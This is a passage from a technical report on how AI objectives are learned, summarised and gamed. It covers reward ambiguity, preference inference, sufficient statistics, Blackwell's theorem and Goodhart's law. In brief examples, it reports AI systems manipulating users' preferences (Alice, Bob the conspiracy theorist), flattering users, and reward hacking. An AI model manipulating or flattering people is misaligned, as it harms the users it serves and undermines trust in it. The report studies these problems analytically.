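| Total for the direct route | 5 | 3 |
| Total for the route with a stop, discounted | 7.2 | 5.2 |

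Both totals fall by 2, the value of Φ at the depot. This happens on any route, because shaping adds γΦ(s′) on arrival in a state and subtracts Φ(s′) on departure, and the two cancel after discounting. Only −Φ at the starting point is left, and it is the same for every route. The stop is therefore better by 2.2 under both reward functions. Even a Boltzmann-rational courier, who sometimes chooses the worse route, would behave identically under both.

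A dispatcher can safely use either reward function to recommend the best route, but a manager can't safely use either to find out whether the courier enjoys the last leg, because the reward for that leg is 8 under R and −2 under R′.

The two functions can also stop having the same best route. Suppose the dispatcher learns R′ from the courier's behaviour and then uses it for a courier who discounts more heavily, with γ = 0.5. The direct route is better under R, by 5 to 4, but the stop is better under R′, by 6 to 3. The shaping terms cancelled before only because they used the same discount rate as the total.

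A change in the environment can expose a different ambiguity. Suppose a shortcut gets the courier to the customer on time half the time, while the main road has a guaranteed reward of 3. Under the true reward function, arriving on time by the shortcut is worth 10 and arriving late is worth −10. A second function swaps these two values. The shortcut has an expected reward of 0 under both functions, so the main road is better under both, and the courier's choice of road cannot show which function is the true one. Then the city repairs the shortcut, and the courier arrives on time 90% of the time. The shortcut's expected reward becomes 8 under the true function but −8 under the other. A dispatcher who had learned the second function would keep using the main road and get 5 less true reward per trip on average.

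Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states while leaving the expected reward unchanged in the old environment. They prove that if some actions have different consequences in the new environment, then for any expected rewards we choose for those actions there, some reward function produces them and still fits the old data perfectly. This ambiguity arises only when the reward depends on the next state as well as the current state and action.

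The dispatcher could ask the courier whether arriving late is better than arriving on time to resolve the ambiguity. A second data source helps only if it distinguishes cases that the first cannot. Skalse and colleagues find that most common data sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments. Watching the courier before and after the road repair would have distinguished the two functions.

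Comparisons between short pieces of behaviour are especially informative if people make mistakes in a known way, because the frequency of mistakes then shows how far apart two options are in value, as with the Boltzmann-rational expert. With unlimited data, such comparisons determine the reward for every step that can occur. Perfectly consistent comparisons show only the order of the options, which may not be enough when actions have uncertain results. The advantage of noisy answers depends on the right model of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely fit the models exactly.

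### When the person's rationality is unknown

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines how to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour without assuming anything about how those preferences lead to actions. It describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. It includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and wants to work out R.

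A woman who eats a slice of cake every afternoon might want cake and choose well, might want to avoid cake and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or might have no preferences and eat it out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Observing her in more environments doesn't solve the problem, because there is also such a planner for her complete policy across all of them.

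An AI that tried to serve her could therefore do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by *regret*, the difference between what a policy achieves and the best any policy could achieve. They use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy the AI adopts, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives that policy at least half of the greatest possible regret.

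Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They consider three pairs that no one would accept as an account of a real person:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward function that is zero everywhere
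- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

All three are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. If (p, R) is the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, a short program can construct the first of the three by running p on R to get π, wrapping π in a planner that ignores its input, and attaching a reward of zero. These steps add at most a constant c bits to the length of the simplest pair, and c doesn't grow with the complexity of the person.

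The same method reverses any account of what someone wants. Let −p be the planner that changes the sign of the reward function it receives and then applies p. Given −R, it produces p(R), which is the same policy. The pair (−p, −R) therefore fits the behaviour perfectly and takes only a few more bits to describe than (p, R), so simplicity alone provides little basis for choosing between a person's reward function and its negative.

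A few bits can still matter, because a standard way to turn complexity into probability halves the probability for each extra bit. An explanation that is ten bits longer is then about a thousand times less likely. If reversing the sign twice adds ten bits, a sensible account of the woman would be far more probable than its negative. But complexity depends on the programming language, and switching languages can add or remove a constant number of bits, so a ten-bit advantage in one reasonable language may disappear in another.

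Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, for informal reasons, that a sensible account of a person is considerably more complex than the three pairs above. A sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is, for instance how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the account has to include judgements that the behaviour doesn't settle. And philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without success. These reasons establish that a sensible account is complicated, but not that a shorter one exists. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might contain something like the person's actual wants and biases.

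Another objection is that the argument proves too much. One could also explain the history of the universe by writing all of it into the initial conditions and adding a law that does nothing, yet physicists manage to use simplicity to find laws. The analogy is strongest for prediction, because every compatible pair gives the same observed behaviour. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes attributing preferences to people to predict them from doing so to satisfy them. All compatible pairs give the same prediction about the cake, but an assistant that wants to help the woman has to know whether to buy more. The objection still has some force, because physicists face a similar problem when they ask what would have happened under different initial conditions, but prediction alone doesn't solve that problem.

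Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers preferences needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these. They suggest that humans already share such assumptions, because people constantly make similar judgements about what others want.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives an optimistic and a pessimistic answer to how many assumptions an AI needs to learn what people prefer, and doesn't settle which is right. On the optimistic answer, a small number of labelled examples is enough, such as a case in which an irrelevant number influences a price, labelled as a bias. With these, a program might learn roughly what a preference is and then interpret psychology papers and novels correctly. Without them, a paper is just more human behaviour, which the program can predict without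 learning which parts are true. On the pessimistic answer, preferences and biases rely on much the same machinery in the brain, so a few examples generalise badly and the program makes large mistakes wherever nobody has provided labels.

In a comment on his post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If someone eats cake every day but disapproves of doing so, the mismatch is a clue to a possible bias. Martin accepts that this still requires assumptions, since the disapproval might itself be biased, but thinks it might require fewer.

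### How much information an objective takes

A designer who knows exactly what they want still has to convey it to the AI. In the preprint *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer who sends an AI a message of k bits, from which the AI constructs its proxy reward function. The mutual information between the true reward function and the proxy cannot exceed k bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers contain at most 20 bits, so they can distinguish at most about a million objectives. The bound applies whether the designer writes code or trains the AI on people's choices.

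An objective that is almost right may also be inadequate for some uses. Another preprint, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), describes an AI that controls two railway switches. The switches have four settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last one makes two trains crash. The AI has learned the first three values perfectly but assigns 1.0 to the crash. Someone who only asks it to compare the three safe settings will always get the right answer, but if the AI chooses the setting it values most, the trains will crash.

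Cross and colleagues prove that a value function that is wrong about a single outcome can lead a powerful optimiser to the worst outcome whenever people value some outcomes more than others and consider none of them perfect. The proof does not show that training tends to produce such errors, but it does mean that a developer cannot rule them out by measuring the share of outcomes on which the AI agrees with people.

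### When the system changes what people want

All of these methods assume that the person's objective stays the same while someone tries to learn it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, so that Alice ends up eating badly but is truly satisfied.

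Suppose a second assistant helps Alice to eat well, and she is just as satisfied. A customer survey would give both assistants the same score, but by the standards Alice had at the start, only the second has done what she asked. The survey score therefore doesn't determine the target under her original θ, and the first assistant helped change her θ.

Carroll and colleagues model a changing objective by giving the person a state of mind θ at each step, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can affect the next θ. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every θ the person could come to have.

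In their main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. The first exposure has a reward of −100, because Bob still has his original preferences, and each later one has a reward of 100. If the AI maximises the sum of these rewards, each based on Bob's preferences at the time, its best policy over three or more steps is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. It would never do this if it maximised his original reward function, but always would if it maximised his later one.

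If the description of the world included Bob's state of mind, the AI could predict how he would change. Each action would still have one value for the original Bob and another for the later one, so someone would have to decide which value counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
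| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier judgements |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on improving on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May permit little except inaction |
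| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Can still reward influence, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen judgement | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every judgement the person could come to have | May permit only inaction |

An AI that optimises a person's initial reward gains nothing by making them easier to please, but it can still manipulate them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him one and draw him back if he loses interest. Asking him again every month may not help, because he will keep giving the same answer. The initial reward can even encourage the AI to change people. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. To satisfy his original ambition, the AI pushes him into poetry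 and keeps him there, even though he is unhappy at every step.

Changing how far ahead the AI plans does not reliably solve the problem either. An AI with a longer horizon has more time to make up for any reward it loses by changing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple class of cases where the person can change only once and cannot change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will always bring the change about. A short horizon can also cause harm. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

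Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to optimising real-time reward. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished replies comes close to optimising final reward, which could help explain why such models flatter their users. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, and the flattery is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

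Even if we knew every reward function and exactly how the AI affects them, we might still be unable to determine the right objective. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, such as an AI persuading a reluctant child to take piano lessons that the child will come to love. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but encourage the child. Since the two cases have the same formal description, no function of that description can give both answers.

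Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between a person's past and future selves. It permits a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the permitted policies, it selects one that no other can beat under one reward function without doing worse under another. This would allow a tutor to change a pupil's interests as long as the pupil would approve both before and after. ParetoUD requires a definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to give for a system that people already use every day. It also ignores any state of mind that the person aspires to but cannot reach.

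In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that ParetoUD permits. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when this happens, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

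## Summaries that suffice for one objective or for many

A developer who expects the mix of requests to change can prepare by publishing more than an average score. How many numbers they need depends on which changes are possible.

### Weighted sums

Suppose the target under each objective θ is a weighted sum c_θ·x, and the developer publishes the numbers Mx. By the row-space criterion, these numbers determine the targets for a family of objectives exactly when every c_θ lies in the row space of M. The row space then contains the *span* of the vectors c_θ, which is the set of all their weighted combinations. The developer therefore needs at least as many numbers as the span has dimensions, however many objectives there are.

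In the three-model example, a service with a share q of coding requests has the weights (q, 1 − q). Any two different mixes span the whole plane. One number is therefore too few for even two mixes, but two numbers can be enough for all of them. Suppose the developer publishes the average failure rate f, which is one minus the score, and the medical failure rate m. The coding failure rate is then 2f − m, and the expected failure rate for any mix is

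q(2f − m) + (1 − q)m = 2qf + (1 − 2q)m.

For model A, f is 0.10 and m is 0.18. At 90% coding, the formula gives 0.18 − 0.144 = 0.036, the same rate as before.

With ten kinds of request and no limit on how the mix can change, the developer needs ten failure rates, one for each kind. But if the coding share changes while the other nine kinds keep the same proportions among themselves, the developer needs only the failure rate on coding and the average failure rate on the other requests. Those two numbers are no longer enough if, say, questions about drug doses later make up a larger share of the other requests.

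### Sufficient statistics

The developer must also estimate failure rates from a limited number of tests. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced sufficient statistics for problems of this kind. A *statistic* is anything computed from data. It is *sufficient* for an unknown quantity if, once we know the statistic, the probabilities of the full data no longer depend on that quantity.

Suppose someone tosses a coin three times, and each toss independently has an unknown probability p of landing heads. The sequences HHT, HTH and THH each have probability p²(1 − p). Given two heads, each sequence has probability one third, whatever p is. The number of heads is therefore sufficient for p, and the order of the tosses adds no evidence about p.

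The Fisher–Neyman factorisation theorem gives a quick way to check this. A statistic S is sufficient for p if and only if the probability of the data x has the form

g(S(x), p) · k(x),

where k does not depend on p. For n tosses with s heads, the probability is p^s(1 − p)^(n − s), so g is this whole expression and k is 1.

The proof is short when the data can take only finitely many values. If the probability has this form, dividing it by the total probability of all data with the same value of S cancels g, leaving an expression that does not involve p. Conversely, the probability of x is the probability of S(x) times the probability of x given S(x), and if S is sufficient, only the first factor depends on p.

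This theorem splits a *likelihood*, the probability of the data as a function of p, into a product. In the rest of this report, factorisation means writing a target as a function of a summary, T(x) = h(S(x)). The two are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. The number of heads is sufficient for p, yet it doesn't determine whether the first toss was heads, because HHT and THH have the same number. It doesn't determine p either, since any coin that can land both ways can produce two heads in three tosses. (Statistics textbooks usually write θ for the unknown quantity, but here θ always means the objective.)

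Sufficiency also depends on assumptions about how the data arise. Suppose a tester runs 100 coding prompts and 100 medical prompts. If the model has the same probability of failing each prompt, independently of the others, the total number of failures is sufficient for that probability. If the two kinds of prompt have different failure rates, the tester needs to keep both counts. The total is not sufficient for the pair of rates, because ten medical failures and no coding failures give the same total as five of each but are evidence of different weaknesses.

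Some computer scientists use "sufficient" for the other kind of factorisation. In *Descriptive History Representations*, Tennenholtz, Jeong and colleagues (2025) study programs that compress a long history h into a short record E(h). They call the record *f-sufficient* if some function of E(h) and the policy π equals f(h; π) for every history and policy. This is the earlier criterion for a user who knows the objective, with π in place of θ. In one example, a recommender system turns a customer's past purchases into a written profile. The profile must contain enough to answer a chosen set of questions, such as whether the customer prefers one item to another, but it can leave out anything those questions don't require.

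### Blackwell's theorem

In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. Suppose a model is either dangerous or safe, and a regulator can use one of three sources. The first is a questionnaire that flags most dangerous models and a few safe ones. The second is a careless clerk's report of the questionnaire's result, which the clerk reverses a quarter of the time. The third is an attempt to break the model's safeguards, which works on half of dangerous models and never on safe ones.

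| Model | Questionnaire flags it | Clerk reports a flag | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Safe | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |

The clerk's figure for dangerous models is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70, and the figure for safe models is calculated the same way. The report is a *garbling* of the questionnaire, which means someone can produce it from the questionnaire's result by a random process that doesn't depend on whether the model is dangerous.

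Blackwell's theorem states that one source is at least as good as another for every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. The "if" direction is easy to show. A regulator with the questionnaire can imitate the clerk by reversing a quarter of the results at random, then act as they would have on the clerk's report, so they never have to do worse than a regulator who has only the report.

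For the other direction, suppose there are finitely many states and results, and source 2 is not a garbling of source 1. We can write each source as a table of probabilities like the one above.

1. The tables that someone can produce by garbling source 1 form a convex set, because choosing at random between two garblings is also a garbling.
2. The table for source 2 lies outside this set, so a flat surface separates them. In other words, we can give each cell a weight so that the weighted total is higher for source 2 than for any garbling of source 1.
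3. These weights define a decision problem. The available actions are the possible results of source 2, and the weight in each cell is the payoff for taking that action in that state, with all states equally likely.
4. Someone with source 2 takes the action that matches its result and gets the higher total. Any strategy based on source 1 amounts to a garbling of it and gets less.

Neither the questionnaire nor the attack is a garbling of the other. To imitate the attack exactly using the questionnaire's result, the regulator must never report a success for a safe model. But safe models can get either result, so the regulator could never report a success at all, whereas the attack succeeds on half of dangerous models. In the other direction, the attack fails on all safe models and half of dangerous ones, and no random process applied to its result can separate the two groups.

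The theorem therefore guarantees that each source is better for some decision. The next table gives the expected loss from the best use of each source when half of all models are dangerous.

| Loss from releasing a dangerous model | Loss from withholding a safe model | No test | Questionnaire | Clerk | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
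| 1 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The questionnaire is best in the first two rows. In the last row, withholding a safe model does so much harm that a regulator should ignore the questionnaire's flags and release every model. The attack is still useful there because a successful attack proves that the model is dangerous. The questionnaire ranks first on accuracy, at 90% against 75%, but that ranking is only reliable for decisions in which both mistakes are equally bad. The clerk's report does no better than the questionnaire in any row, and by Blackwell's theorem the same is true of any row that could be added.

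A sufficient statistic is a garbling of the data that can be reversed without knowing the parameter. For example, the number of heads is a garbling of a sequence of coin tosses. Given two heads in three tosses, someone can pick HHT, HTH or THH with equal probability, and the resulting sequence has the same probabilities as a real one, whatever the probability of heads, p. The number of heads is therefore as useful as the full sequence for any decision that depends on p.

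### Le Cam deficiency

Blackwell's comparison often gives no ranking, as with the questionnaire and the attack. Lucien Le Cam, another statistician, proposed measuring how closely one source can imitate another. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models*, defines the *deficiency* of source P₁ relative to source P₂ as

δ(P₁, P₂) = inf_K sup_ω ‖K P₁,ω − P₂,ω‖.

Here ω is the unknown state, such as "dangerous", and K is a random process that turns results from P₁ into imitations of results from P₂. The double bars denote *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The formula takes the largest distance over all states for each K, then the smallest of these values over all K. In finite cases, a deficiency of zero means that P₂ is an exact garbling of P₁.

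A regulator with the questionnaire can best imitate the attack by reporting a success for half of the flagged models and none of the others. Dangerous models then get a reported success with probability 0.45 instead of 0.50, and safe models with probability 0.05 instead of 0. No other process has a smaller worst-case error, so the deficiency is 0.05. A regulator with the attack can best imitate the questionnaire by flagging every model on which the attack succeeds and a third of the rest. Dangerous models are then flagged with probability about 0.67 instead of 0.90, and safe models with probability about 0.33 instead of 0.10, so the deficiency is about 0.23.

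These numbers limit how much a decision-maker can lose by switching sources. If all losses are between 0 and 1, any strategy based on the attack has a counterpart based on the questionnaire whose expected loss is at most 0.05 higher, whichever state is true. The limit grows in proportion to the scale of the losses. In the last row of the previous table, losses go up to 20, so the limit is 1.0, and the actual difference is 0.25.

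*Complementary Information Sources*, a 2026 preprint, adds two cautions. Errors add up, so if one source can imitate a second to within 0.05, and the second can imitate a third to within 0.05, the first is guaranteed to imitate the third only to within 0.10. Deficiency also has to hold for every state, so a user who already knows how likely each state is would need a different measure. Mariucci notes that deficiencies are hard to calculate exactly, so statisticians usually settle for upper bounds.

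### Correcting a proxy with a few labels

The preprint *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) applies deficiency to *prediction-powered inference*. This method uses a trained model's predictions as a proxy for the outcomes of many cases, then corrects the result with a small sample of cases whose real outcomes are known.

Suppose an AI grader reads 10,000 conversations and labels 4% as harmful. People then read 500 similar conversations and find that 6% are harmful. The grader labels 5% of the same 500 as harmful, which is one percentage point too low, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 conversations is 5%.

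Datta and colleagues prove that if the proxy is not sufficient in Blackwell's sense, its deficiency relative to the full data is greater than zero. So for some decision, no strategy based on the proxy can match the best strategy based on the full data in every state. They extend this conclusion to strategies that also use the small labelled sample. The extension is plausible, because 500 human labels contain less information than 10,000, but the proof accompanying the theorem compares the full data with the proxy alone.

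The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss or the number of decisions it affects, and Datta and colleagues emphasise that the method's guarantees still hold for its intended target. The corrected estimate can be accurate for the overall rate of harm. If a clinic later asks about medical conversations only, the same correction may be wrong, because the grader may miss more harm in those conversations than in others.

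### What an agent has to remember

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns which actions bring the most reward. It often works with a compressed description of its *state*, or situation, because a camera image, for example, contains far more detail than the agent needs. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) define two standards for such a description, φ(s), given a set of possible reward functions.

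- The description is *π\*-sufficient* if, for every reward function in the set, any two states with the same description have the same optimal policy.
- It is *Q\*-sufficient* if, for every reward function in the set, any two states with the same description have the same optimal value for each action. This value, Q\*(s, a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

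Both definitions apply the level-set criterion to each reward function in turn, but the second, Q\*-sufficiency, is stricter. A robot that should turn right both one step and ten steps from its goal can treat the two states as the same when choosing an action, although their values differ. Rakelly and colleagues point out that a description can be good enough to express the best policy but not good enough for Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, to find it. Q\*-sufficiency guarantees that Q-learning will eventually find that policy.

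Developers often train the description before they know the reward. One common method keeps the details of the present state that best predict future states, without using the agent's actions. It maximises the mutual information I(Z_t; Z_{t+k}) between the description now and the description k steps later.

Rakelly and colleagues give a counterexample with four states and two actions. Two of the states lead to the same pair of next states, but the action that reaches the reward from one state leads away from it in the other. The agent picks actions at random in the training data, so both states lead to each next state half the time. Merging the two states therefore doesn't make the future any harder to predict, and a description that merges them can still maximise the objective. An agent that uses this description can't tell which action to take, and gets only half the reward.

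A second method keeps the details that help identify which action led from one state to the next. This can discard anything the agent doesn't control, such as the colour of a traffic light for a self-driving car. Rakelly and colleagues prove that this method can also fail, even if the description must predict the immediate reward as well.

Both failures also occurred in a simple video game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. Descriptions trained to identify actions recorded the position of the fruit poorly, and agents that used them learned more slowly and scored lower. In another version, the agent also had to open a gripper to catch the fruit. The description produced by the method that ignores actions predicted whether the gripper was open about as well as chance, so the best the agent could do was to move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random.

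A third method, which predicts the next state from the present state *and* the action, worked in both versions. Rakelly and colleagues prove that it is sufficient for every reward function that depends on the state, provided the data cover all states and training finds the true maximum. However, the description has to keep everything that can be predicted, including details that no task will need.

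### Values and actions

Q\* contains a separate value for each action, so the best action can be read from it. Many methods instead use V\*, a single number that gives the value of a state when the agent acts optimally. The earlier number-line example, in which Hyeon and colleagues stored only the distance to a goal, concerns V\*, so it doesn't contradict the result that Q\*-sufficiency implies π\*-sufficiency.

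Hyeon and colleagues also tested this on a problem small enough to solve by exhaustive search, in which an agent on a 4 × 4 grid has to pick up a red or blue cube and put it in a given place. They tried many ways of compressing the goal and measured how much information about the optimal values and actions each one lost. Success depended much more on keeping information about actions than on keeping information about values. Keeping only the directions to the goal tended to succeed, even though this discards the distances that determine the value, while keeping only the exact optimal value often failed, as the distance did on the number line.

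On the OGBench cube tasks mentioned earlier, agents succeeded more often with records trained to predict actions than with records trained to estimate values. The success rates were 53% and 5% when the agent had only camera images, and 28% and 1% on a task with four cubes and no images.

### Summaries for rewards that change

Some methods summarise the environment so that an agent can handle a reward function that nobody has specified yet. The simplest is the *successor representation*, which records how often the agent will visit each state if it follows a fixed policy, with later visits discounted. The value of that policy is then the sum of these discounted visits, weighted by each state's reward.

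Suppose a hospital robot always goes from a corridor to a kitchen and then to a ward, where its route ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, its discounted visits to the three places are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and these numbers are its successor representation from the corridor. If a visit to the kitchen is worth 2 and a visit to the ward is worth 10, the route is worth 1.8 + 8.1 = 9.9. If the hospital changes these rewards to 5 and 1, the robot can calculate the new value, 4.5 + 0.81 = 5.31, without learning anything new. But the successor representation describes only this route. If the hospital starts rewarding visits to the laundry, the robot can correctly calculate that this route earns nothing from them, but it can't use the successor representation to work out how to get there.

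*Successor features* replace the list of states with a shorter list of features that a designer chooses, such as "in a patient area" or "near the lift". The agent learns the discounted total of each feature under a policy, and these totals give the policy's value for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. This is the span condition again, with the features as the rows of M. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) objects that an agent that may have to reach any point in a continuous space would need infinitely many features, one for each possible goal.

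They propose *forward-backward representations*, which don't require a designer to choose features and which cover many policies at once. The agent learns two functions, F and B, that each output a list of d numbers. In an environment with finitely many states, the method works as follows.

1. For every list z of d numbers, define a policy π_z that takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z in each state s.
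2. Train F and B so that F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) equals the expected number of discounted visits to state s′ with action a′, after starting with action a in state s and then following π_z.
3. When someone specifies a reward function r, calculate z_r by adding up r(s′, a′)B(s′, a′) over all states and actions.
4. Follow the policy π_z with z = z_r.

Multiplying the visits in step 2 by the rewards and adding them up gives F(s, a, z_r)·z_r, the value of action a under the chosen policy. The method works because the policy chooses the action that maximises this value, and a policy that always takes the best action by its own values is optimal.

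The guarantee weakens gradually if training is imperfect. If the predicted visits have an average error of at most ε, the policy's total reward falls short of the best possible total by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 3 times the largest reward, while the total can be up to 100 times the largest reward.

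In the preprint *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an exact solution requires the list length d to be at least the number of combinations of state and action. A maze with 100 squares and four possible moves would need lists of at least 400 numbers. In continuous environments, no finite list is long enough.

They also prove that with shorter lists, the error in the predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some reward functions. The argument is the same as for weighted sums. If d is less than the number of combinations, some non-zero reward function gives z_r = 0, so the agent predicts a value of zero for every action. Multiplying that reward function by 1,000 makes the true values 1,000 times larger, but the prediction is still zero. More training can't remove this error. The result doesn't show that such reward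 functions are common in practice.

Zheng and colleagues suggest a simpler method that learns the visits for one fixed policy and then improves on that policy once for each new reward. It was more stable in training and performed 24% better on average across ten simulated environments, but it is not meant to find the optimal policy for every reward.

### The cost of more objectives

A summary that suffices for a family of objectives also suffices for any smaller family within it. It stops sufficing if a new objective distinguishes two systems to which the summary gives the same value. The coarsest summary that suffices for a family is the list of all its targets, one for each objective θ, or anything equivalent to that list. If every pair of systems differs under at least one objective, a sufficient summary must give every system a different value.

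Rakelly and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, a similar result for agents: any description that suffices for every task contains at least as much information as the smallest one that predicts the next state as well as possible.

A summary can be shorter if designers can rule out some objectives in advance. Touati and Ollivier trained an agent to reach any of 148 positions in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Because the reward depended only on the agent's position, the learned representation B had to represent only positions rather than the whole screen, and lists of about 100 numbers worked well. In a simple maze, lists of 25 numbers were too short to pinpoint the goal, and the agent often stopped right next to it.

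Keeping all the information can also hurt performance. In one of Hyeon and colleagues' tasks with three cubes, an agent succeeded 23% of the time when it used the uncompressed goal and 41% of the time when it used records trained to predict actions. The uncompressed goal contains everything needed to choose an action, but the agent's planner has to predict each intermediate goal, and irrelevant details make that harder.

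## Goodhart's law and its formal versions

The results on sufficiency concern systems as they stand, whereas Goodhart's law concerns what happens once somebody starts pushing the score up.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that spending rises and falls with the amount of money in bank accounts, and caps that amount to limit spending. Banks and their customers then find other ways to pay, so the amount in accounts no longer predicts spending.

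The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities. She adapted it from a line that Keith Hoskin had published a year earlier.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had published versions of a similar idea since 1969. In his best-known wording, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more open it is to corruption and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

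Goodhart claimed only that a relationship between two quantities tends to collapse, while Strathern's version covers any measure and omits "tends to". Under either version, the score S becomes a worse guide to the target T, but T may go up, go down or stay the same. Campbell also claimed that the thing being measured can get worse. He wrote in 1976 that when test scores become the goal of teaching, they lose their value as indicators and distort the education.

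### Four mechanisms

None of these wordings is precise enough to prove or refute. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and describes four mechanisms by which this happens.

In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for error. The applicant with the best mark on Koretz's vocabulary test probably has a strong vocabulary, but she probably also knew more of the 40 words than her vocabulary would predict. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental mechanism because it affects every inexact proxy.

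In *extremal* Goodhart, the highest scores occur in conditions unlike those in which the relationship between proxy and target was observed. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a rule that predicts storm damage from its readings fails in the worst storms. A straight line fitted to data fails in the same way when the relationship curves beyond the range of the data.

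*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the target. A company may use accurate records of wind speed to decide where to build windmills, but the records can still mislead it because enough windmills in one place will slow the wind there.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

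Regressional and extremal effects can arise when people only select among existing systems, whereas the other two require somebody to act on the systems or respond to the proxy. Several of these effects often occur at once.

### A score with random error

The simplest model of regressional Goodhart is

S = T + e,

where e is an error. Suppose T and e are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among systems with a score of s, T and e must add up to s. Nothing in the model distinguishes one from the other, so they have the same average, which must be s/2.

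If a developer makes 1,000 versions of a model and picks the one with the highest score, that version will have a score of about 4.6 and a target value of about 2.3, on average. The average version has a target value of 0, so selection improves the target a great deal, but only half as much as it improves the score. Selecting on the target directly would give a target value of about 3.2.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for independent normal variables. When both means are zero, it is

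E[T | S = s] = s · Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)).

If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the target, on average 80% of a score comes from the target. This share is the same for every score, so in this model the expected target always rises with the score. If stronger selection makes the target fall, at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong.

### When extreme errors are common

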